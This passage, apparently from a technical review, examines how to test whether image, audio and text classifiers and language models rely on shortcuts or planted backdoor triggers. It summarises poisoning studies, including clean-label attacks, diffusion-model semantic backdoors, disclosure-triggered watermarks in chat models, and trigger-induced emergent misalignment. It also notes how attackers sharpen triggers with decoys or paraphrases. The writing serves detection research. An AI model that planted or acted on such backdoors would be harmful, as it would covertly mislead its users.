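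By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, however, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The network might have lost more accuracy if they had removed the texture as thoroughly. A small drop in accuracy after an edit is weak evidence that a classifier doesn't need a cue unless the edit removed the cue.

### Masking the cue or suppressing the object

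Conflict tests and removal tests answer different questions, so it helps to run both. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, did this with CIFAR-10 images. They laid one of ten textures over each image and varied how often the texture matched the object's class in training, from 10% of the time (chance) to 100%. They then tested each classifier on four kinds of image:

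- matched images, in which texture and object agree as they did in training
- conflict images, in which they indicate different classes
- images without the texture
- images with the object blurred and faded until little but texture remains

In the main experiment, the classifiers were probes trained on raw pixels or on the features of six networks that Park and colleagues left unchanged. The results are averages over all seven types of input.

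| Texture matched the object in training | Correct on matched images | Correct on conflict images | Chose the texture's class on conflict images | Correct without the texture | Chose the texture's class with the object suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% | 35.8% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% | 48.0% |
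| 100% | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% | 83.7% |
| 100%, degraded images | 83.6% | 5.6% | 77.3% | 12.9% | 98.1% |

Accuracy on matched images rose as accuracy on conflict images fell, so an ordinary test set would have ranked the classifiers in nearly the reverse of the correct order. The last two rows show why the conflict test isn't enough. Both sets of probes nearly always failed when texture and object disagreed. But without the texture, the probes trained on clear images got 35.6% right, well above the 10% expected from guessing, while those trained on degraded images got 12.9%. This suggests that the first set had learned something about the objects but relied on the texture when it was present, while the second had learned almost nothing about the objects.

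Underfitting, or learning too little from the training data, could also explain such differences. To address this, Park and colleagues compared probes with nearly equal accuracy on matched images. Two probes on the same vision transformer scored 89.4% and 89.1% on matched images, but 72.5% and 3.7% on conflict images. The first had trained with textures that matched half the time, and the second with degraded images and perfectly predictive textures.

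When whole networks were trained, the benefit of an unreliable texture did not last. Networks first trained on images whose textures predicted the label no better than chance scored 30.5% on conflict images. After one more pass through data with highly predictive textures, they scored 4.7%, and after 48 passes, zero. A test for the concept therefore has to be repeated after any fine-tuning.

### A patch that did not help

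A cue planted in the training data may not become a shortcut. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, put a small magenta square in the top left corner of every image from two groups of classes in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs. Two other groups had no square. At test time, they made a masked copy of each image by covering the magenta square with a black one. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

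A network trained from scratch on these four groups scored 62.8% on the patched images and 60.8% on the same images with the patch masked. A shortcut would be expected to cause a drop, but the masked score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so the drop could easily be chance. A network that first learned eight other groups and then trained on these in the ordinary way went from 60.0% to 69.5% when the black square covered the patch. Four other methods of continued training also gave higher scores on the masked images.

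Gu and Shi conclude that the patch distracted the networks that had earlier training. The patch was of little use for classification, since both patched groups carried the same square. But the test compares a magenta square with a black one, and the two may affect a network differently for reasons unrelated to training. Scores on the original images, with neither square, would help separate these explanations.

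### Background sounds

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, used unedited recordings to test for shortcuts. They chose five pairs of sounds that often occur together, such as applause and laughter. For each pair, they trained a classifier on clips in which the target sound always came with the background sound, while clips from other classes never contained the background sound. They then tested the classifier on target clips with and without the background sound.

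To judge whether a difference could be chance, they used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set of the same size at random from the existing clips, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. This shows how much the result depends on which clips were in the test. Each score in the table below is the average of the share of target clips the classifier recognised and the share of other clips it correctly rejected. The last column gives the same difference for a classifier trained without the background sound.

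| Target and background | With background | Without background | Drop | Drop for a classifier trained without the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | 7.5 points | −9.8 points |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | −0.6 points | −3.5 points |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | 17.6 points | 8.3 points |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | 13.0 points | 0.6 points |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | 26.8 points | 0.0 points |

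The drop was statistically significant for every pair except the dog and the clock (bootstrap p = 0.433). Bolaños and colleagues therefore treat the classifier as having learned no shortcut for that pair. The test used about 50 dog clips, and each score had a margin of error of 6.6 points, so it could have missed a small drop.

The drops in score understate the effect on the target sounds. The clips from other classes were identical in both tests, so the whole change came from the target clips. These count for half of the score, so the share of liquid sounds that the classifier recognised must have fallen by about 54 points.

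The clips without the background are different recordings, though, so they may be easier or harder for other reasons. The last column roughly shows how much this matters. A classifier that had never trained on birds with wind still did 8.3 points better on the windy clips, so nearly half of the 17.6-point drop may not come from a shortcut. For applause, the correction goes the other way, because the clips with laughter were harder for a classifier trained without it.

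### Contrast sets

A contrast set changes the concept and leaves as much of the surface as possible alone, whereas the tests so far mostly change the cue. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that a dataset's creators make small edits to its test examples that change the correct label. In one IMDb review, the edits turned a promising premise into a perfect one and "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" into a deep connection with the audience. The length, subject and style hardly changed. Gardner and colleagues advise against consulting a model during editing, because the examples would then reflect that model's weaknesses.

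Gardner and colleagues edited 488 IMDb reviews in this way. BERT labelled 93.8% of the original reviews correctly and 84.2% of the edited ones. On a sample, people scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edits had not made the reviews confusing. BERT labelled both versions of a review correctly in 77.8% of cases, a measure they call consistency.

Consistency is useful because a classifier that responds only to surface cues will give both versions the same label. It will then be right about exactly one of them, so its accuracy will be 50% and its consistency zero. BERT's three scores imply that it almost never got both versions wrong. In about 22% of pairs, it got one version right and one wrong, which means that it gave the same label before and after the sentiment changed.

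For a poisoned classifier, a tester can add the trigger to both versions of each review, which fills all four cells of the two-by-two table with closely matched texts. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove that the classifier uses the concept. The editors can try only a few of the possible changes, and a classifier may handle those but fail on others.

### Accuracy on the worst-off group

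Sometimes the test data already contain all four combinations of concept and cue, and the tester only has to sort them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided data into groups by label and cue and reported the lowest accuracy of any group:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\, P(f(x) = y \mid x \text{ in group } g)$$

The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way had an average accuracy of 97.3% on test images, but only 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background. On the training images, it scored 100% even for that combination, so it had memorised the exceptions without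 learning to ignore the background.

More recent networks still show the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. In *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026), networks given standard training averaged 96.8% on Waterbirds but scored 75.8% on the worst group. On UrbanCars, where both the scenery and a nearby object tend to match the type of car, they averaged 94.7% but scored 47.7% on the worst group.

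In the invented sentiment table, the worst group is positive reviews with the trigger, where accuracy is 3%. An ordinary test set would contain almost no such reviews, so average accuracy would stay near 95%. Measuring worst-group accuracy works only if the tester knows which cue to sort by, and a group's accuracy may hide differences within that group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one training method had slightly better worst-group accuracy than its rivals on the original data, but that this accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the mix of examples within the smallest group changed.

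### When a model learns the trigger

Most poisoned classifiers still use the intended concept because most of their training examples have no trigger, and they need some other way to label those. They may label the triggered examples using either the concept or the trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) showed that in clean-label attacks, a model tends to ignore the trigger when it can easily classify the poisoned images without it.

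They first added a trigger to undistorted CIFAR-10 images of the target class. Even with 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the class, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for only one of the ten classes. They then distorted the images slightly before adding the trigger, using changes calculated to mislead a separate network. People could still recognise the objects. With 75 of these distorted images, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the classes.

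Making the images hard to recognise is not enough for the attack to work. Tsipras and colleagues found that adding a little random noise strengthened the attack, but adding a lot made it fail. They attribute the failure to very noisy images containing almost no competing evidence. A model can learn from such images to use the trigger when it has no other evidence, but this doesn't help the attacker when the trigger appears on a clear picture of a different object. The calculated distortions add features of a wrong class, so the model learns to follow the trigger even when the rest of the image indicates another class.

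They also applied a masking test to the training data. Throughout training, the model's error on the poisoned images stayed low with the trigger and high without it, although the model classified ordinary test images well. It had learned the concept from the clean images and the trigger from the poisoned ones. However, when they poisoned every image of the target class, the model relied entirely on the trigger to recognise that class and misclassified all of that class's test images when the trigger was absent.

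These results are a reason to measure the trigger's effect separately on easy and difficult inputs. A trigger sentence that doesn't change the label of an enthusiastic review may determine the label of a lukewarm one, and testing only clear examples would miss this effect.

### Unnatural inputs and control edits

The classifier never trained on images with black squares or birds cut out of one photograph and pasted into another, so its output might change because the edited images look strange. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, show that this happens. They blacked out small patches of ImageNet pictures and found that a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when they started with the patches that mattered least to the original prediction. Once they had covered a quarter of the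 picture, most of its predictions had little to do with the original object.

Vision transformers offer a way around the problem because they divide a picture into pieces called tokens, and a tester can leave out the tokens for one region without replacing them. Jain and colleagues found that the network they tested then kept its original answers until much more of the picture was removed. Retraining a ResNet with random patches blacked out also reduced the bias, but retraining produces a different classifier, which is a poor substitute for the one that somebody may have poisoned.

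A control edit disturbs the input in a similar way to the test edit, but without the change being tested. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used one to measure how much image classifiers depend on backgrounds. They cut out the main object and pasted it onto a background from a random class. As a control, they pasted it onto a different background from its own class. A ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds, and 76.3% with random-class backgrounds.

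The control accounts for 13.9 points of the 19.9-point drop, leaving 6.0 points that suggest reliance on the background's class. Without the control, the whole drop would have looked like such reliance. Some of the 13.9 points may still reflect real use of the background, since a new background from the same class can suit the object less well than the original did.

Screening the edited images also helps. Wang and Lu compared original images with copies that had a cue removed, and excluded pairs in which the edit failed, substantially changed other content or left obvious traces. For masks, Gu and Shi recommend covering equal areas at random locations, changing the colour of the mask, and applying the mask to classes that never had the cue. If all of these lower accuracy as much as masking the suspected cue does, the result is no evidence about whether the classifier relies on that cue.

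In text, the control edit can be an unrelated sentence of the same length. Suppose inserting "The film lasts two hours" raises the share of positive reviews labelled "negative" from 4% to 9%. Then 5 points of the 93-point increase in the invented table would come from inserting any sentence, and the other 88 from the specific sentence "He is a strong actor".

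## Testing whether the trigger is a concept or a fixed pattern

Comparing "He is a strong actor" with an unrelated sentence of the same length shows how much the sentence affects the classifier's output, but not which part of it has the effect. The classifier may have memorised the whole string, or it may respond to the adjective, to the frame "He is a … actor", or to any praise of a male actor, however it is worded.

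A tester needs two kinds of new input to tell whether the trigger is a concept or a fixed pattern. Held-out wordings express the concept in ways that never appeared in the poisoned training data. Near misses copy the trigger's form but lack the property that is supposed to activate the backdoor. If the backdoor responds to the concept, it should activate on held-out wordings and stay inactive on near misses.

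### Designing the test

The table gives the label that a poisoned classifier would return for a clearly positive review under three simple hypotheses about what it learned.

| Sentence added to the review | Memorised the phrase | Learned the frame | Learned the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is a strong actor | negative | negative | negative |
| He is a robust actor | positive | negative | negative |
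| He is a Canadian actor | positive | negative | positive |
| His performance had real force | positive | positive | negative |

The unseen synonym "robust" rules out a memorised phrase, but it can't separate the frame from the concept, because the sentence contains both. "He is a Canadian actor" keeps the frame and drops the praise, while "His performance had real force" does the reverse. Let $A_{\text{new}}$ be the share of positive reviews that turn negative when the tester expresses the concept in a new frame, and $A_{\text{near}}$ the share that turn negative when the tester uses the trained frame without the concept. Then

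$$C = A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{near}}$$

is 1 for a classifier that responds only to the concept, −1 for one that responds only to the frame, and 0 for one that memorised the phrase. A classifier that turns negative at any insertion also scores 0, but both of its rates are high, so the tester should report the two rates as well as the difference.

More near misses can test the parts of the concept. "She is a strong actor" tests whether the actor has to be male, and "He is a strong swimmer" tests whether the man has to be an actor. Antonyms are harder to interpret. "He is a weak actor" is a criticism, so even an unpoisoned sentiment classifier should become a little more negative. Neutral adjectives mostly avoid this problem, and comparison with a clean twin can measure any remaining effect.

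The same design works for images, although *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) notes that research on semantic backdoors in image classifiers is relatively scarce. If the trigger is, for example, a car and an aeroplane appearing together, as in the EX-RAY tests, held-out inputs would show other cars and aeroplanes together, from new angles. Near misses would show only one of the two, or two other kinds of object in the same colours as the car and aeroplane.

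### Why ordinary inputs are not near misses

Many studies check for false activations on ordinary inputs, which is a much easier test. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes its triggers as semantic, although each is a combination of particular words. One-word triggers caused false activations on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 general-purpose queries, and five-word triggers on 0.1%. Few everyday queries contain all the words in a five-word trigger, so the low rate doesn't show how the model would respond to a harmless query that contained them all.

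Even the easy test can show that a backdoor is poorly confined to its trigger. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) trained separate copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to call an "oracle", each with a different candidate trigger. With triggers that looked like formatted instructions, such as "Answer Choices: (A)", the models called the oracle on 94% to 95% of inputs with the trigger and 0% to 18% of inputs without it. With medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse", they called it on 28% to 29% of inputs without the trigger. A model poisoned with no trigger called it 32% of the time, so the medical phrases barely confined the behaviour.

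An attacker who wants a precise trigger can add near misses to the training data. Khilar, for example, used decoys such as "Nadir protocol:" for the trigger "Zenith protocol:". Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, where the trigger is a scene that combines a subject, an action, an object and a setting. The image generator is meant to produce the attacker's picture for any prompt that describes the whole scene.

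To plant it, they edit the matrices that pass information from the text to the image. Write $W$ for one of these matrices before the edit and $W'$ for the same matrix afterwards, and let $c$ be the encoded text of a prompt. Leaving out weighting factors for individual matrices, the edit minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert W'c_i - Wc_{\text{target}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \lVert W'c_j - Wc_j \rVert^2$$

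The first sum runs over different wordings of the trigger scene and pulls each towards the attacker's target prompt. The second runs over fragments of those wordings and keeps the model's response to each one unchanged. Chen and colleagues report 100% attack success.

The fragments are useful near misses because a weaker attack might activate on half of the scene. But every fragment lacks at least one element of the scene, so a model could pass this test by checking only that all the elements are present, in any arrangement. If the trigger were a dog chasing a man on a beach, a man chasing a dog on a beach would test whether the model had learned the whole scene or only its elements.

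### Unseen synonyms and paraphrases in the actor study

Yavuz and Gursoy measure a bias backdoor success rate (BBSR) with synonyms, which they call U-BBSR, and with paraphrases, which they call P-BBSR. U-BBSR (for "unseen") is the share of positive test reviews that the classifier labels negative when the inserted phrase contains an adjective the attacker never used, by default "robust". For P-BBSR (for "paraphrased"), they inserted the trained trigger, had a language model rewrite the resulting text in several ways, and averaged the share of rewrites that the classifier labeled negative.

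The next table gives their main results for classifiers trained with "powerful" as the adjective. Each cell shows the success rates, in per cent, on the trained phrase, the unseen adjective and paraphrases. The first two columns are logistic regression and naive Bayes, the traditional classifiers for which they report results.

| Poison rate | Logistic, IMDb | Bayes, IMDb | LSTM, IMDb | BERT, IMDb | RoBERTa, IMDb | BERT, SST | RoBERTa, SST |
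|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 24 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 3 / 4 | 100 / 100 / 33 |
| 3% | 6 / 3 / 2 | 3 / 0 / 1 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 7 | 100 / 100 / 16 | 100 / 100 / 20 | 100 / 0 / 1 |
| 5% | 42 / 3 / 10 | 21 / 3 / 5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 5 | 100 / 48 / 8 | 100 / 58 / 4 | 100 / 3 / 5 |
| 10% | 100 / 21 / 27 | 76 / 3 / 10 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 13 | 100 / 100 / 11 | 100 / 100 / 24 | 100 / 70 / 7 |
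| 15% | 100 / 58 / 30 | 94 / 18 / 14 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 10 | 100 / 100 / 8 | 100 / 100 / 19 | 100 / 100 / 42 |

On SST, the LSTM never learned the backdoor and scored zero on all three measures at every poison rate.

Yavuz and Gursoy conclude that the classifiers do more than memorise the trigger word and can carry the bias over to new words. The first claim is well supported, because BERT classified every test review as negative when it contained a word that the attacker had never planted. The second is harder to accept, partly because the results are so uneven. RoBERTa on SST responded to "robust" 100% of the time with 1% poison, then 0%, 3%, 70% and 100% as the poison rate rose. We would not expect a model to learn a bias, lose it and then relearn it as it saw more poisoned examples.

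The number of test reviews also appears to be small. Nearly all the rates for trained and unseen words are multiples of 1/33, and the paraphrase rates are multiples of 1/165, which suggests 33 positive reviews with five paraphrases of each. A rate of 3% would then mean a single review. The study gives one figure per setting, with no spread across random seeds, so some of the swings may be differences between training runs.

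### Did the classifiers learn the frame?

The unseen adjectives fit grammatically in place of the trained one, as in "robust actor", so the test sentences apparently kept the rest of the frame. Yavuz and Gursoy then used GloVe, a set of word vectors built from how often words appear near each other, to pick five adjectives for each trigger at increasing distances from it. For "powerful", these were "strong", "formidable", "good", "dependable" and "likeable". For "strong", they were "stronger", "significant", "great", "durable" and "magnetic".

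At a 10% poisoning rate on IMDb, BERT labeled every review negative for all five replacements of "powerful" and all five of "strong". The LSTM did the same for "powerful" but hardly responded to any replacement for "strong". For both words, the attack succeeded less often on RoBERTa as the replacements got farther from the original word.

Yavuz and Gursoy take BERT's steady 100% as a sign of general bias, but it could equally mean that the adjective doesn't matter. A classifier that had learned a bias against strong actors should respond less to a likeable one, as RoBERTa may have done. Most of the replacement words are complimentary, so BERT might have learned a broader concept, such as any praise for a male actor. But the results would look the same if it had learned the frame around the adjective instead.

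Classifiers learn frames easily. The syntactic attack uses only a frame, which in the version that *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tested is a subordinate clause followed by a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Raghuram and colleagues found that a word's context can matter more than the word itself. After they trained FLAN-T5 on poisoned reviews ending with "tell me seriously", the full phrase produced the attacker's label on 99.2% of SST-2 test reviews, compared with 20.9% for "seriously" alone. A version trained without poison gave that label to 9.9% of reviews with the full phrase.

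They also trained the classifier with the phrase at the end of each review, then tested it with the phrase elsewhere. The attack succeeded 67.9% of the time with the phrase at the start and 35.2% with it at random positions. The words and their meaning hadn't changed, so that backdoor depended heavily on form.

A phrase may also act as a trigger because it is unusual. *BadNL* (2020) described an attack that replaces words with rare synonyms and attributed its success to the classifier linking rare phrase patterns to the attacker's label. "Durable actor" and "robust actor" are odd phrases in a film review, so a classifier might respond to their oddness.

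However, the frame can't explain every result. With 5% poison on IMDb, all the BERT and RoBERTa models responded to their trained phrase 100% of the time, but their responses to "robust" depended on which adjective the attacker had used:

| Trained adjective | BERT, response to "robust" | RoBERTa, response to "robust" |
|---|---|---|
| strong | 21% | 79% |
| powerful | 100% | 48% |
| capable | 0% | 0% |
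| vigorous | 0% | 100% |

The BERT model trained on "vigorous" did not respond to "robust" in the same frame, so the trigger required more than the frame: either the trained adjective or something closer to it. The two words are reasonably close in meaning, so this isn't good evidence for a concept either. The same attack may well have produced a memorised word in one model and a learned frame in another, which is a reason to run the full test on each trained model rather than generalising from one.

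Yavuz and Gursoy report no tests with antonyms, deliberately neutral adjectives or female actors. Two of their replacements for "vigorous", "visible" and "complete", are the closest to neutral, but they chose these words for their distance from the trigger. Distance in GloVe is a poor substitute for a control, because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts and so have similar vectors.

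To settle whether the BERT model that responded to every replacement for "powerful" is detecting praise or just the frame "He is a ... actor", a tester could insert "He is a Canadian actor", "He is a tall actor" and a few dozen similar sentences into the same positive reviews. If the model then labels nearly all the reviews negative, it responds to the frame. If it labels almost none negative, the adjective has to be favourable, and the tester can go on to try "She is a powerful actor" and praise in other frames. The tester should also run a clean twin of the model on the same sentences and on some equally odd phrases unrelated to actors.

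### Why the paraphrase results are hard to interpret

Paraphrasing changes the frame as well as the words, so P-BBSR looks like a better test of the concept. On IMDb, BERT's P-BBSR scores were between 1% and 13%, and RoBERTa's were no more than 16%. On SST, the highest scores were 24% and 42%. The backdoor therefore mostly failed when the wording changed.

But the rewriting program can distort the result in either direction. It rewrites the whole review, so it may drop the inserted sentence or turn "powerful" into something that is no longer praise. Yavuz and Gursoy partly acknowledge this when they note that paraphrasing changes meaning. A failure is then weak evidence about the classifier. The program may also leave "powerful actor" untouched, so a success could be ordinary memorisation. Sorting the paraphrases by whether they still contain the praise, and whether they still contain the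 trained words, would separate these cases.

The results also lack a baseline for paraphrased reviews without the trigger. BERT misclassified about 9% of ordinary IMDb reviews, so a paraphrase score of 5% to 13% might reflect ordinary errors. It might also be a real effect, since BERT scored only 1% with 1% poison. Testing paraphrases of the same reviews without the inserted sentence would distinguish between these explanations.

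The LSTM's results on IMDb are the strangest. At poison rates of 3% and above, it scored 100% on the trained phrase, the unseen adjective and the paraphrases, while its clean accuracy stayed between 81% and 85%. BERT, which started with extensive knowledge of English, responded to so few paraphrases that it seems unlikely a small network trained from scratch had learned what praise for a male actor means. More plausibly, the LSTM had learned some loose surface cue that the rewriting program tends to keep or create. If so, the study's highest P-BBSR scores came from the model least likely to have learned the concept.

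### Rephrased triggers in language models

Generative language models are trained on far more text than these classifiers, so we might expect their backdoors to follow meaning more closely, but the tests have similar gaps. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) planted "slowly", "gradually" and "carefully" as triggers in a system that steers a small robot vehicle. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with the trained words and more than 75% of the time with the unseen words "tardily" and "slower". The five words tested did not include "quickly", which would have been a good near miss.

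Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, makes a stronger claim. Emergent misalignment is a language model's tendency to give harmful answers on many subjects after training on harmful examples of one narrow kind. Saxena trained models on bad medical advice, always with an instruction to respond within "start" and "end" tags, and then asked eight unrelated open-ended questions. A second language model judged the answers. These are the shares of misaligned answers from Qwen 2.5 14B in two such experiments:

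| Instruction at test time | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Tags, trained wording | 21.8% |
| Tags, direct rephrasing | 11.2% |
| Tags, vague rephrasing | 10.0% |
| No tag instruction | under 0.2% |
| Begin with "it looks like a duck", trained wording | 17.5% |
| Begin with "it quacks like a duck" | 23.8% |
| Begin with "it walks like a duck" | 17.5% |
| Begin with "it's probably a duck" | 15.0% |
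| No duck instruction | near zero |

Fixed-pattern triggers often work even after they are altered. In the FLAN-T5 experiment, one word from a three-word trigger still doubled the rate of the attacker's label, and Li and colleagues got harmful answers from triggers broken into syllables. These results weaken Saxena's argument that a trigger which survives rephrasing must work through meaning, because that argument relies on classical backdoors being so brittle that changing a single character can disable them.

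Every duck phrase in the table contains the word "duck", and every tag instruction names the same tags. The duck results are therefore consistent with a model that responds to "duck" in any context. The instruction "Begin with 'it looks like a goose'" would test this, as would a harmless question about feeding ducks. The harmful training answers were also enclosed in the tags, so any instruction that gets the model to write the opening tag recreates the text that came before every harmful answer in training, whether or not the model connects the new instruction by meaning to the one used in training.

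The higher rate for "quacks" is weaker evidence than it looks. Saxena describes 400 answers per condition, but all the duck rates match whole numbers of answers out of 80. If 80 is the true sample size, the gap between 17.5% and 23.8% is five answers, which could easily be due to chance.

### Separating held-out wordings from trained ones

The best held-out test in these studies is in *The Poisoned Conversation*, by Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026). They altered two models that chat and draw, OmniGen2 and BAGEL, so that a personal disclosure early in a conversation makes the models add an invisible watermark to a later, unrelated picture. For each of 13 disclosures, they wrote eleven wordings by hand, trained on six and tested on the other five. For pregnancy, the training wordings included "I am expecting", and the held-out ones included "My due date is coming up next month", which shares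 almost no vocabulary with the training wordings.

They also trained on the exact phrase alone and compared the results for ten disclosures. The figures below are the shares of paraphrased disclosures the attacker could detect from the picture, at a threshold that falsely flags 5% of neutral conversations.

| Model and disclosure | Trained on the exact phrase | Trained with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
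| OmniGen2, average of ten | 85.5% | 91.8% |
| OmniGen2, "I am autistic" | 85.0% | 57.2% |
| BAGEL, average of ten | 53.0% | 88.6% |
| BAGEL, "I have a criminal record" | 15.2% | 95.4% |
| BAGEL, "I am Hindu" | 92.4% | 94.4% |

On BAGEL, some backdoors trained on a single phrase responded almost only to that phrase, while others responded to nearly any wording, depending on the disclosure. Training on varied wordings largely removed this difference. So an attacker who wants a semantic trigger can often get one by writing a handful of paraphrases, and a tester can't tell from the kind of attack whether the trigger is a concept or a fixed pattern.

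Braun and colleagues did not test near misses. They excluded the vocabulary of the sensitive topics from the neutral conversations, so the models never had to handle "My sister is pregnant" or "I am not pregnant". The triggered conversations also shared a fixed pattern. Braun and colleagues put the disclosure in front of the user's messages with no punctuation after it, as in "I am pregnant So, I suppose…". They inserted the held-out wordings the same way and inserted nothing in the neutral conversations, so a model could detect the clumsy join. A gibberish detector did detect it, flagging 46.1% of the triggered conversations and 18.5% of the clean ones, but only 19.0% of the triggered ones once the disclosure was a properly punctuated sentence.

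Two of their other results make it unlikely that the join explains everything. After training on an exact phrase about a criminal record, BAGEL responded weakly to paraphrases, so the join was not enough to activate that backdoor. Braun and colleagues also trained a single OmniGen2 model on three disclosures, each with its own hidden message. In all 1,500 triggered pictures, the correct message was easier to read than the other two. Since all three disclosures had the same join, the model must have used something in the disclosures themselves to select the message. Giving several triggers the same frame but different outcomes is a good way to control for the frame.

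### Topic triggers and inferred triggers

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) compared semantic triggers with fixed tokens. The semantic triggers were questions about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. The fixed tokens were words such as "truck" or "honestly", added to questions on the same topics. An evaluator model scored how negative the answers were, and the paper converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The original Llama-2 model scored 0.13. Averaged over topics and poison rates, the two fixed-token attacks in their simplest form raised the score to 0.21 and 0.22, and the three semantic attacks raised it to 0.37, 0.21 and 0.29.

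Semantic triggers look stronger on average, but the attack that scored 0.37 trained on answers from GPT-4, a more capable model, which Das and colleagues suggest is why it did so well. One of the other semantic attacks did no better than the fixed tokens. The scores also measure only how strongly each backdoor acts, not what activates it. A question about Joe Biden normally contains his name, which is a fixed pattern. Useful tests would describe him without naming him and ask about other politicians. At the highest poison rate, all the training data was poisoned, so the model had no examples from which to learn where the negativity should stop.

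Sometimes the trigger a tester needs to find never appears in the training data because the classifier inferred it from examples. Suppose an attacker poisons reviews that name ten male actors, and the classifier then also labels reviews that name an eleventh as negative. The held-out test then uses male actors the attacker left out, and the near misses are names outside that category, such as male directors or female actors. The near misses should be about as common in the training data as the held-out names, or the classifier might only be separating familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

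A model can also infer the behaviour. Saxena describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which the poisoned examples were individually harmless facts about Hitler, placed behind formatting tags and mixed into a dataset that was 97% normal. The trained model became broadly misaligned, but only when the tags were present. The attacker supplied the trigger directly, while the model inferred the harmful persona from the facts.

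### Inputs that look nothing like the trigger

So far the tester has chosen new inputs with a concept in mind. A program can also search for inputs that activate the backdoor, and such searches often turn up triggers that share neither the form nor the apparent meaning of the planted one. Sun and colleagues found theirs in poisoned image classifiers as follows:

1. Place a noise-removing network in front of the classifier and take the most common answer over many noisy copies of each image. The combined system is less sensitive to tiny changes.
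2. Alter a test image until this smoothed system misclassifies it.
3. Look at the altered image for dense patches of colour.
4. Crop one of these patches, or fill a square with its colour, and paste it onto other images.

The smoothing matters because it tends to make the changes that fool the network resemble features the network uses. Without it, those changes usually look like static to a person.

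Sun and colleagues tried this on six classifiers, trained on two or five ImageNet classes and poisoned with three kinds of attack. The planted trigger succeeded between 59% and 94% of the time. The alternative trigger succeeded more often on every classifier, by 4 to 17 percentage points, while random crops from the altered images succeeded only 8% to 20% of the time. The margins over the planted trigger are probably slightly overstated, since the researchers made several patches by hand, appear to have reported the best, and tested on 50 or 200 images.

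When Sun and colleagues trained classifiers with triggers of different colours, the patches in the altered images mostly matched the trigger's colour, which suggests that the classifiers had learned to respond to colour. A classifier that has seen a small multicoloured square next to the wrong label can reduce its training error by responding to a blob of saturated red or blue, and nothing in the data makes it learn the exact arrangement of pixels. Colour does not explain every result, however. Against a classifier poisoned with a black and white pattern, two noisy crops that looked nothing like the pattern succeeded 88.6% and 83.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the pattern itself.

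To compare poisoned classifiers with clean ones, Sun and colleagues had five people who were new to backdoors build triggers with their method. The triggers succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones, so poisoning made effective triggers much easier to find. The clean classifiers may still have had natural backdoors, since Tao and colleagues found such backdoors in clean models with a more powerful automatic search.

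### A shared direction inside the network

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why such different inputs can work. A network for small colour images reduces 3,072 pixel values to a much shorter list of features, 512 in the paper, before it assigns a label. Many changes to the pixels therefore have nearly the same effect on the features. If the last layer has learned to return the attacker's label whenever the features shift in a certain direction, any change to the pixels that causes that shift will produce the label.

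They estimate the direction by averaging the features of clean images, $\mu_{\text{clean}}$, and of the same images with the trigger, $\mu_{\text{trig}}$:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

In one CIFAR-10 network, they moved the features of 100 images along $d$ without touching the pixels. The average probability of the attacker's label rose from about 7% to about 90% at six tenths of the shift that the trigger causes, and to nearly 100% at the full shift. To find alternative triggers, they then adjusted the pixels of each image to increase

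$$J(x) = -\text{CE}(f(x), a) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x), d\rangle$$

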